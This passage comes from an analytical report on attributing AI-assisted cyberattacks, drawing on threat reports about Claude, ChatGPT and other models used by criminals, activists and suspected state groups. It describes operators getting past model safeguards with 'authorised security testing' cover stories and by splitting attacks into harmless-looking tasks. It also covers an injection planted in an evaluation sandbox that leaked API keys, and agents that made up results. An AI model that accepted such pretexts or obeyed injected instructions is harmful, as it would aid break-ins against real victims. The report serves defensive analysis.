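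The evidence in the Korean-language case is weaker. The published report on it, *The Coordinated Embassy Hunt* by the security firm Trellix, describes a spying campaign against embassies in Seoul between March and July 2025. Trellix found servers and malware that matched those of Kimsuky, a North Korean group also known as APT43. But 62% of the attackers' activity was in China's time zone and only 35.5% was in Korea's. The attackers also stopped for three days at Qingming, a Chinese holiday, and showed no clear pause for Korean holidays. Daily Security Review's *XenoRAT Malware Campaign Targets Embassies in South Korea* reports that Trellix attributed the campaign to the group with medium confidence.

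These clues conflict less than they seem to, because servers and malware help to identify a group, while working hours and holidays help to locate it. North Korean operators living in China would fit all the clues, and Trellix notes that Kimsuky is known for operating from Chinese and Russian addresses. Chinese operators helping or imitating Kimsuky would also fit. The attackers' 54 decoy documents were in languages including Persian, Arabic and French, but these were meant to fool diplomats, so they are very little help in identifying the attackers.

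OpenAI wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution", and it found no evidence that its models had generated the malware in the embassy campaign. Its findings therefore do not support the claim that North Korea used ChatGPT to attack embassies. The two companies' reports also do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI's comparison with North Korean activity relied partly on the overlap with Trellix's report. If Trellix identified the wrong group, the comparison would probably be wrong too.

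In the Russian-language case, OpenAI judged that one operator managed several accounts and had apparent ties to criminal groups, but it couldn't verify anything the operator did outside ChatGPT. Speaking Russian doesn't establish a person's nationality or employer.

### Clues that AI weakens

Investigators have long examined phishing emails for errors that reveal the writer's first language. A language model removes most of these errors. The Chinese-language operators used ChatGPT to write emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and OpenAI thought fluency was one of the main advantages they wanted. Some of the emails still had implausible contact details in their signatures.

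Attackers' methods are also becoming more alike. Anyone can download PentAGI, a framework in which AI agents look for and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Anthropic found it, or tools derived from it, in several unrelated operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a suspected Chinese group use two other agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. If an extortion gang had used the same frameworks, the firm might have recorded much the same sequence of scans. Many attackers also now rent malware or share tools, according to Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), so AI isn't the only cause. But a model can also make shared code harder to find by rewriting malware with little effort. The suspected Russian spying operation GTG-20006 did this whenever security software detected its programs.

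Anthropic went further in September 2026, writing that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. It had seen a lone hacktivist, criminals and a suspected state operator all run campaigns against many victims, work that would previously have needed teams. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that states carry out one in five attacks and that state attacks are 20 times as likely as others to involve elaborate custom tools. Finding such tools would then raise the chance that a state is responsible from 20% to 83%. If AI reduces the ratio from 20 to 2, finding them would raise the chance only to 33%.

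Anthropic is probably right about the direction of this change, but it chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often low-skilled attackers carry out such campaigns. Skill was already an imperfect clue to who was behind an attack. OpenAI described the operators in its Chinese-language case as technically competent but unsophisticated, and they protected their malware's traffic with a simple fixed key.

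The physical resources needed for an attack can still help identify who carried it out. Rid and Buchanan thought that only a few governments could have tested Stuxnet, because the test needed the same type of centrifuge that Iran used. AI can help an attacker write code that targets a centrifuge, but the attacker would still need to get the centrifuge to test it.

### Stolen keys and fake resellers

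A stolen API key can hide an attacker for weeks. Anthropic describes ShinyHunters affiliates who used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The hacktivist GTG-50029 ran an entire month-long campaign this way, mixing attack traffic with the key owners' legitimate requests.

"The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis" (Caltagirone et al., 2013) notes that a victim's property in one attack can become infrastructure in the next. A stolen key leads an AI developer to the key's owner instead of the attacker, just as the hijacked computer leads the hospital to the bakery. Developers should therefore consider whether the owner is a victim before treating them as a suspect.

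Resellers complicate matters further. Some people buy access to AI models through intermediaries, often because they are cheaper. The developer may then see only the reseller's account, even if hundreds of people are using it. A dishonest reseller can do more damage, as in the case of a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021. One member used the alias "kl1zy". The scheme worked as follows:

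1. The group advertised cheap access to Claude.
2. Customers signed up and installed the reseller's software.
3. The group secretly sent their requests to a different AI model.
4. The software stole the customers' login details for their real Anthropic accounts.
5. The group sold those details to other resellers, who used them for malicious purposes.

The scheme makes attacks harder to trace in two ways. If a customer had planned an attack through the fake service, Anthropic would have had no record of the requests, because they went to another model. And someone who bought a customer's stolen login could carry out an attack that appeared in Anthropic's logs under the customer's name.

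An account may reveal little about its user even if it wasn't stolen. Google saw a Chinese-linked group, UNC6201, try to use a public script that automatically opens premium AI accounts, gets past the text-message check and then cancels the subscription. The phone number on such an account doesn't identify a particular person. Google suggests that developers look for the network addresses of services that pool many accounts. This could help them find the intermediary, but not necessarily the person using it.

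### What attackers reveal to the developer

People often tell an AI agent what they want, whereas malware rarely includes its author's reasons for writing it. The criminal group GTG-50020, for example, broke into AI companies' systems, and Anthropic could report that the group's stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model. A company whose keys the group stole might reasonably have assumed that it wanted only the keys.

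Agents work better with background information, so operators save it for them. The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 kept target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next. A developer that can read such files may be able to link months of activity to the same operator, even if the operator changes servers. Anthropic identified two of this group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this, but it would be fairly easy if the operators used the same AI model for hacking and for their job applications.

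A careless operator may be traceable even when using a stolen key. While ShinyHunters affiliates were using stolen access, one of them, a French speaker with the alias "frkoo", apparently kept building an online shop for stolen payment cards. Even if the key belonged to a stranger, the shop would still connect the activity to frkoo.

Prompts can also be misleading. Besides posing as a security researcher, an operator who expects someone to read the logs could write in a second language or invent an employer with almost no effort. The more convincing evidence is what the operator needs to do the work, such as a working password for a server or an unfinished program that reappears over several weeks.

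Investigators may also be able to identify the operator from prompts without learning who the sponsor is. In one case, a propaganda operation rather than a cyberattack, Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Anthropic found signs that one or more of the agency's customers had an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It couldn't confirm who those customers were and found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

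### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Outsiders can check some of what AI developers publish. Anthropic lists network addresses, domains and Telegram group numbers from several operations, and a company that finds one of the addresses in its own logs can investigate further. This helps to confirm which machines were used and may connect attacks by the same group, but it can't confirm who was using an account. Anthropic doesn't name the two students or publish the evidence that identified them, so readers have to trust its judgement.

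There are good reasons to withhold details. Publishing conversations could expose victims' data or identify an innocent key owner, and wrongly naming an undergraduate as a spy could ruin the student's life. Attackers also read these reports, and Careto's operators dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky exposing it.

Rid and Buchanan nevertheless argue for publishing more of an investigation's findings, because other researchers can then correct and extend them. Several companies and institutes worked out how Stuxnet functioned by analysing the same code. Investigators of AI misuse have also built on each other's work, though in propaganda cases rather than cyberattacks. OpenAI used a report by Anthropic to link an operation on Claude to people OpenAI had previously banned from ChatGPT. In another case, involving a radio station in the Central African Republic, the investigative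 project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic and independently confirmed the identities of those involved.

Without outside confirmation of this kind, a developer's attribution is best treated as evidence from a single well-placed source. It is often the best evidence available, but a second company that repeats it adds nothing. Developers could make their attributions easier to judge, without publishing private conversations, by stating separately how confident they are about the account, the person, the group and the sponsor, and what type of evidence supports each. OpenAI came close to this in the Korean-language case, where it listed the similarities to North Korean activity but declined to name a culprit.

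## External criminals and politically motivated individuals

People in this class attack for money or for a cause. No government directs them, and they don't use a position of trust at an AI developer. Hackers hired by private clients also count as external criminals, such as a freelancer whom a building firm pays to steal a rival's bid.

Investigators can often establish the motive, since a ransom demand is strong evidence that an attacker wants money. It is much harder to show that no government was involved, because investigators may have missed a secret payment. In practice, an operator belongs in this class if there is good evidence of a private motive and no known evidence of state direction or inside access, though new evidence could change the classification.

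### An extortionist with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) provides an early detailed case. An operator that Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group) used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code on the user's computer, to steal organisations' data and threaten to release it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

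The operator gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which included a cover story about authorised security testing and a list of preferred methods. The agent scanned thousands of remote-login points for weaknesses, and during break-ins it identified important servers and collected passwords. It then sorted the stolen data, used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that appeared when a victim's machine started up. According to Anthropic, the agent made both strategic and tactical decisions, including which data to take. Much of the campaign was therefore at the level of agent operation, although a person still set the goals.

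The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

These demands are strong evidence of motive, but there is very little evidence of who the operator was. The operator told the model to reply in Russian, and Anthropic names no individual or group. The agent extracted export-controlled documents from one victim, a defence contractor. A sample ransom note in the report threatens to tell export-control agencies about the breach, which a spy would be unlikely to do, although the theft of military documents would normally suggest espionage. Anthropic labels the note "simulated", so it illustrates the operator's approach rather than reproducing a note that a victim received.

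### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

Anthropic's September 2026 report groups the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates under the label GTG-50014.

One affiliate broke into an online software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate took the login tokens described earlier, and agents did nearly all of the work. Software providers are attractive targets because they may hold data from hundreds of organisations, and sometimes the means to log in to their systems. Customers can lose their data without having made any mistake, and the attackers can then threaten to release both the provider's data and its customers' data. Depending on the counting method, this break-in could have one victim or about 201.

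An attacker broke into another software provider and took data from thousands of customer organisations. The attacker used Claude to help work out how the provider's systems granted access and build tools for copying data in bulk.

The French speaker known as frkoo used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. These credentials and a second collection of stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave frkoo access in most of the confirmed breaches. The shop where frkoo sold stolen card details had a web address imitating the French national police. Anthropic thinks this was branding rather than a trick to catch victims.

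The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted stolen material on a public website to pressure the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One attacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

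These operators almost certainly wanted money, but their link to ShinyHunters is less certain. Anthropic acknowledges that the affiliates had their own tools and ways of working, and connects them by their shared approaches and objectives. Many gangs steal data and threaten to leak it, so this similarity alone is fairly weak evidence of membership, though Anthropic may have better evidence that it hasn't published. The uncertainty matters little for classifying them, because a thief who falsely claimed to belong to ShinyHunters would still be an external criminal.

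### An outsider looking for an unreleased model

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking actor that used to attack hotel-booking and financial technology companies. In one break-in, it took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. It then turned to AI companies:

1. It planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software.
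2. The sandbox followed the instructions and gave up the credentials it held, including the vendor's API keys for several AI providers.
3. The actor used these keys to continue attacking the vendor, and to attack unrelated targets at the same time.
4. It tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

The actor tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from customers' systems and that the actor never got into Anthropic's own. Anthropic reports how many AI companies the actor attacked, but not how many it broke into.

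Developers give some outside evaluators and trusted customers early access to unreleased models, so people other than employees could leak or misuse one. A thief could also steal an evaluator's or customer's password. If an unreleased model were used in an attack, the developer would need to find out whose credentials the attacker used and whether the attacker owned or had stolen them.

Attackers can also enter an AI developer's network through ordinary business software from outside suppliers. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, described agents reportedly reaching Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. This route makes it harder to assume that anyone inside an AI developer's network works there, but it doesn't identify who was behind the agents. Access to business systems is also not the same as access to a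 model.

Anthropic doesn't explain why GTG-50020 wanted the model. The actor might have hoped to sell access to it or use it for further break-ins. A foreign intelligence service would also want an unreleased model, so the target alone doesn't establish a criminal motive. The actor's history is better evidence of one. Besides the extortion attempts, it ran a system for opening fraudulent accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and another for capturing the identity documents of people who thought a real company was verifying them.

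### The activist

In spring 2026, an operator whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and companies that supplied their software. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the operator had gained internal access to at least 14. It didn't name the political movement concerned. According to Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d'extrême droite françaises* (2026), the victims included several French far-right organisations.

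The operator used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid password and worked on at least four victims' sites. At a platform for managing political campaigns, agents took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. Other stolen material included donor and membership records, student applications, some from minors, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages.

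The operator also had Claude help build a search engine called "fafsearch", which combined this material with tens of millions of records from other breaches, including national health identifiers. Visitors to the operator's dark-web sites could look up people connected to the movement by name. Even someone who had only made a small donation could have had their political views published next to their personal details.

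Anthropic attributes all this to one French-speaking person, but doesn't explain how it ruled out a small team. The operator used stolen API keys, so there was no ordinary customer account to examine. In *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, Paquette (2026) described what appears to be the same campaign and left open whether one hacker or a team was responsible. He also reported that the attacker had used at least one Chinese AI model. This fits Anthropic's finding that the operator's agents checked results from different models, and means Anthropic probably saw only part of the work.

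The operator's motive is also less certain than the word "hacktivist" suggests. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't described the operator's specific motivations. A searchable list of a movement's supporters is strong evidence of a wish to harm or expose them, because a thief would normally sell such data. But the operator also took payment data and put encrypted archives for each victim on a leak site, as extortion gangs sometimes do. Anthropic reports no ransom demand, so a political motive is the better explanation.

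### Do activists belong with criminals?

There is a reasonable case for grouping criminals with politically motivated individuals. Breaking into a political party's database is generally a crime whether or not the intruder makes money. Activists and thieves are also both outsiders to the AI developer, and may use the same stolen keys and public agent frameworks. A developer would try to stop both in much the same way.

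The argument for separating criminals from politically motivated individuals is that motive affects who gets attacked and what might end the attack. An activist may see a small think tank as a top target, even if a thief might ignore it because it has no money. Victims can sometimes pay a thief to stop, though the thief may not honor the deal, but an activist who wants to expose a party's donors has little reason to accept payment. Combining the two groups would also make financial crime look more common than it is. It is probably best to keep both in the broad class of external actors with no known government sponsor and record motive separately.

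The boundary between activists and states is harder to draw, because a government can invent an activist group to hide behind. Handala Hack Team, which presents itself as a group of hacktivists, claimed in July 2025 to have broken into Iran International, a Persian-language television channel. RRM Canada's *Iran-linked hacker group doxes journalists and amplifies leaked information through AI chatbots*, from a Canadian government unit, notes that many sources have associated the group with Iran's intelligence services. That is enough to call Handala state-linked. The reported role of AI came after the information was leaked, when chatbots repeated details of it to users, so this wouldn't count as an AI-enabled cyberattack.

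No published evidence connects GTG-50029 to a government. The table gives some invented findings and how each ought to affect the classification.

| Invented finding about the activist | Effect on the class |
|---|---|
| A foreign government dislikes the same political movement | None, because many private people dislike it too |
| The activist works as an accountant for a government ministry | None, unless the ministry had something to do with the attacks |
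| The activist used a private server that a known state group controls | State-linked |
| An intelligence officer supplied the target list | State actor if the officer was directing the work, otherwise state-linked |
| An intelligence agency paid for each database | State actor if it commissioned the thefts, state-linked if it only bought the data afterwards |

The choice of victims is the clue most likely to mislead people about who an attacker is. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (October 2026) reported that an attacker had reached 429 WordPress administration panels and taken the records from four Ukrainian organisations. Russian intelligence might want such records, but so might a fraudster or a volunteer who supports Russia, so Ukrainian victims alone wouldn't justify classing CyberXero as a state attacker.

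### Evidence from outside the developers' logs

Anthropic's four cases rely heavily on its own records of what people did with Claude. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) uses evidence that didn't depend on an AI developer's records of its customers' conversations. Amazon's security researchers found a publicly accessible server on which an attacker had left attack plans, victims' data and the source code of custom tools. Amazon isn't a neutral outsider, though, since it sells AI services and has invested heavily in Anthropic.

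The attacker, a Russian speaker or a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices are firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. Their login pages were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords, so the attacker didn't need to exploit a flaw in the devices. Some organisations had several affected devices, so the number of victims was probably below 600.

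The attacker used at least two commercial AI models, one to write tools and plan attacks and another for extra advice on moving through a network. In one instance, the attacker gave a model the full internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to break into more of its systems. The AI was used mostly for advice and tool-writing, so it was less involved than in Anthropic's cases. An attack can therefore reach hundreds of devices without an agent running it from start to finish.

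The attacker recorded repeated failures in their notes. Some targets had installed the relevant security updates, and others had closed the connections the attacker needed. When a plan didn't work, the attacker struggled to adapt it and usually moved on to an easier victim. But in several organisations, the attacker obtained the complete database of login credentials.

AWS calls the attacker "financially motivated" in its introduction, but in its detailed assessment it describes this motive only as "suspected", citing the indiscriminate targeting and low skill. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before a ransomware attack because a victim with working backups has less reason to pay. AWS doesn't report a ransom demand. Its evidence of motive is therefore weaker than Anthropic's evidence about GTG-2002, although the attacker was still most likely a criminal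 seeking money. AWS knows of no link to a state-sponsored group.

Low skill may still be a useful clue here, even though Anthropic argues that sophistication no longer reveals who is behind an attack. While AI can make an amateur look like a professional, it is less likely to make a well-trained government team look unable to get past a patched server, unless the team is hiding its skill.

In another large case, someone broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security firm Gambit Security investigated the break-ins. According to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, the attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to the agencies' computers. The attacker had initially posed as part of a bug bounty programme.

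SC Media attributes the campaign to a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) refers to a small group, although both drew on Gambit's research. The stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so this total presumably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died. The motive is also unclear from the type of data, since tax records can be used to commit fraud, embarrass a government or spy. The evidence that AI was used is much more precise than the evidence about who used it.

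### How much the cases show about ordinary crime

Anthropic chose its September 2026 cases because they were notable and novel. As Martin noted, it gave no broader figures for how much misuse it detects. The cases are good evidence that some criminals can run agents against 40 companies, but they can't show whether criminals who use AI usually do this or just ask a chatbot to improve a phishing email.

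The selection of published cases also favours criminals who made mistakes. The FortiGate attacker left plans on an open server, and frkoo exposed a server address and several sets of credentials. A more careful criminal might never appear in a report. Anthropic's preference for notable cases probably makes the average AI-using criminal look more ambitious than they are, and because reports only cover criminals who were caught, the best ones may look careless. Nobody outside the companies can work out the overall effect of these biases.

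Some press coverage went further than the evidence. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) opens by saying that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. The FortiGate case is a counterexample, because AI helped that attacker try many more targets without making them much better at breaking into well-defended ones. GTG-50029's new WordPress exploit is evidence that AI can sometimes make attackers more capable too, although Anthropic doesn't say how skilled that operator was beforehand.

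The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) used the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", which is closer to what the cases support. Anthropic describes the methods as familiar, such as phishing and stolen passwords. It also found that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so AI doesn't account for everything its suspected affiliates did. Anthropic compares the campaigns with what it thinks they would have required a year earlier, but it has no comparison group of similar criminals who worked without AI.

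Cheaper attacks could still change who gets attacked. Shao (2026) drew attention to this possibility in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a small company takes a criminal 40 hours. If the criminal values that time at $50 an hour, the attack costs $2,000. With a 10% chance that the company will pay a $10,000 ransom, the expected income is $1,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If agents reduce the work to four hours and use $100 of computing, the cost falls to $300 and the same company becomes a profitable target. A stolen API key would remove the criminal's computing cost as well.

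If this reasoning is right, the number of small victims should rise. A list of notable cases would probably miss that increase, since it is unlikely to include a ten-person accounting firm that pays a $10,000 ransom. Records from insurers, police and the specialists who help small companies after a cyberattack would be a better test if they also showed whether the attacker had used AI.

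## State actors and people who may work for them

Some government hackers are salaried officers, like the members of Unit 61486 in Shanghai. Others work for contractors or take occasional jobs from an intelligence service, and some people attack a government's enemies without being asked. In their reports, companies use terms like "state-sponsored", "state-nexus" and "state-aligned" for all of these people, often without defining the terms, so it can be hard to tell how close a link to a government the company is claiming.

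### Four relationships with a government

Suppose four hackers each steal the plans for a new port from a neighbouring country's transport ministry. The ministry's logs could look identical in all four cases, even though the hackers have very different relationships with their own government.

| Relationship | The hacker | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | A lieutenant in military intelligence | Payroll or personnel records, or a colleague who can identify the lieutenant |
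| Direction | A freelancer whom an intelligence officer pays to get the plans | A message setting the task, a contract, or a payment for that job |
| Tolerance | A gang that the police leave alone because it robs only foreigners | Proof that officials knew about the gang and chose not to act |
| Alignment | A student who dislikes the neighbouring country | The choice of victim |

The lieutenant and the freelancer are state actors. The gang is state-linked, because officials protect it but don't choose its victims. The student has no connection to the government but might look like a spy, because port plans are something a spy would steal. Alignment with a government's interests is therefore easy to establish but is weak evidence of who sent the attacker.

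Tolerance is probably the hardest to prove. Police may fail to arrest a gang because they don't know who its members are or don't have the staff to investigate. Their failure to act would be stronger evidence of tolerance if foreign police had sent them the members' names and addresses several times.

Employment can be hard to spot too, as with North Korean workers who take foreign jobs under false identities.

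An operator's place in an organisation sometimes shows that a state is directing the work. In the propaganda case involving a Central African radio station, Anthropic called the operation "Russian state-directed" after linking the account's user to Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group. Analysts believe Politology came under the control of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, in late 2023. The user also coordinated with Russian state media. These links are much better evidence of state direction than pro-Russian articles alone, which many people write unprompted.

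### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group that it named GTG-1002. The targets were about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attacks worked roughly as follows:

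1. A person entered a target into a framework that the group had built around Claude Code.
2. The framework divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and gave them to several Claude agents. The operators claimed to work for a cybersecurity company that was testing defences.
3. The agents mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them.
4. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
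5. The agents got in, collected passwords, tried them on other systems, and sorted the data they found by its intelligence value.
6. A person decided what to take.

The agents also kept detailed notes, so a different operator could take over. Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams once it had what it wanted.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. But the estimate leaves out building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had to do this and described it as the hardest part (CyberScoop, *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). In a shorter announcement with the same title as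 its report, Anthropic wrote that AI performed 80 to 90% "of the campaign", which is too broad if the campaign includes this preparation. The announcement also initially gave Claude's speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

Few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins, and VentureBeat reports four out of 30. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, which confuses targets with victims. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, which hindered the attacks because the operators had to check its claims. Guru and colleagues still gave the group their maximum risk score of 100, and wrote that it had compromised government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries.

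### The case for blaming China, and the objections

Anthropic had "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its 13-page report doesn't explain why. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons:

1. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups.
2. Its targets closely matched what China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, would have wanted.
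3. Its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday.
4. Anthropic had other evidence that Klein couldn't disclose.

The overlap with earlier groups may be the best evidence, because it could connect the campaign to operators whom other investigators have studied for years. But its value depends on details that Anthropic didn't publish, such as which groups it meant and whether the overlap was a private server or a relay service that many attackers use. It also depends on whether earlier investigators were right about those groups.

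The targets are evidence that the attackers were aligned with a state. Chemical manufacturers and government agencies fit espionage better than ordinary crime, although criminals often attack technology companies and banks. The office hours and the holiday suggest paid staff in China, but employees of a private contractor would keep the same hours as intelligence officers. The handover to other teams also suggests an organisation, though not necessarily a government, because criminals sell access to each other.

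These reasons make a professional team in China the most likely explanation, and a state sponsor is plausible. They don't show whether any state sponsor employed the team or directed it. The evidence Anthropic withheld may justify its high confidence, but outsiders can't judge that.

Kevin Beaumont, who had already criticised the MIT ransomware paper, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. He also noted that the techniques were all standard and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This reasonably answers the worry that potential victims couldn't protect themselves, but it does less to support the attribution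 to China, because none of those recipients had publicly confirmed the link in that exchange. Another security firm could use the addresses to check the claimed overlap with earlier Chinese groups.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, praised Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to step in. Her objection concerns the 80 to 90% figure more than the attribution to China, and either claim could be right even if the other is wrong.

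Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could use a private one that nobody was watching. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to notice them, as a message to Washington. This seems unlikely, because the operators hid their purpose by disguising their requests as security testing and splitting them into harmless-looking pieces. Google has also found several Chinese groups using Gemini, so it would not be unusual for Chinese hackers to choose a good American model over secrecy. Still, Saade's observation slightly weakens the case that a disciplined intelligence service was responsible, since a contractor working to a deadline might care less about secrecy.

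China's government denied involvement. A denial is weak evidence, because it would deny sponsoring the campaign whether or not it had done so.

Later descriptions of GTG-1002 are more cautious, though on the published evidence the group is state-linked. The entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques calls it a "likely China nexus espionage actor". In September 2026, Anthropic referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The company gave no sign of having changed its assessment and may just have started using "suspected" more often.

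### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

The evidence of a state sponsor is stronger for GTG-20006, the suspected Russian spying operation that used AI to rewrite its malware. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations among its targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and makers of military drones. Some of these organisations had only been scanned or were part of planned attacks, so the number isn't a count of victims, although CyberScoop wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20.

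In confirmed thefts, the group copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied the parts. It took over WhatsApp accounts and turned off read receipts so that victims wouldn't notice. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

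According to Anthropic, people remained in charge of targeting while AI did much of the routine work. For example, AI agents registered web addresses for phishing, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operators mostly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions.

Anthropic wrote that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", a Russian hacking group. This careful wording fits Anthropic's own evidence, which was that one operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz", and that the methods and targets suited Russian espionage. Nothing Anthropic published about the operator's use of Claude shows which agency, if any, JackPoterz worked for. Anthropic relied on other investigators' work to link the account to a known group, and it said so.

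Microsoft (2026) had published a detailed account of the same activity on 31 July, under the name CaptiveCrunch. The attackers tampered with guest Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues. When a traveller connected, the network could send them to a fake Microsoft sign-in page or a page offering malware disguised as a software update. Anthropic saw part of the scheme from the attackers' side. The attackers had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and combined guest records with data from guests' devices to pick out people connected to Ukraine.

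Some small details in the two accounts also match. Microsoft describes malware that used the name "Cloud Sync Service" on victims' computers, and Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc". Both companies describe programs that stopped a victim's computer from updating its malware detection. The companies were probably watching the same operators, because few unrelated groups would share all these details.

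Microsoft attributes the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR. The full argument therefore has four steps:

1. The operators Anthropic saw on Claude are the ones Microsoft calls Storm-2945.
2. Storm-2945 is part of Midnight Blizzard.
3. Midnight Blizzard works for the SVR.
4. The operators therefore work for the SVR.

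Microsoft reports that Storm-2945 resembles another part of Midnight Blizzard in its technical methods, its way of extracting email, its use of messaging apps to deceive people, and its choice of victims. Both groups also used device code phishing, in which an attacker starts signing in to an account and persuades the victim to approve the sign-in by entering a code on a real Microsoft page. Other groups use this technique too, so by itself it is weak evidence of a link.

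Investigators who relied on method alone could have identified the right country, Russia, but the wrong agency. In April, Microsoft (2026) had described a similar campaign in which Forest Blizzard, its name for the Russian military intelligence group APT28, hijacked home and small-office routers to redirect internet traffic. An analyst who looked only at the redirected traffic might have blamed Forest Blizzard for the hotel attacks as well.

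Microsoft's and Anthropic's findings are not fully independent. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic then relied on public reporting that presumably included Microsoft's. If Anthropic had supplied the clue that led Microsoft to Midnight Blizzard, its later agreement with Microsoft would add little evidence. But Microsoft had plenty of evidence of its own, including the malware and attacks on its customers' accounts. The security firm ReliaQuest had also published findings on part of the activity eight days before Microsoft, and thought the attackers wanted corporate travellers' accounts.

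GTG-20006 is probably a state actor, and the public evidence for this is stronger than for any other group covered here. The remaining doubt is mostly about individuals. JackPoterz could be an SVR officer or a contractor, and the published evidence doesn't show which.

### The students in Hunan

GTG-10007 is much harder to classify. Anthropic described it as an espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two were the undergraduates interested in security jobs. CyberScoop's summary suggests that the two students ran everything, but Anthropic refers to multiple operators and doesn't say who the others were. They could have been classmates, or could have included a teacher, an employer or an intelligence officer.

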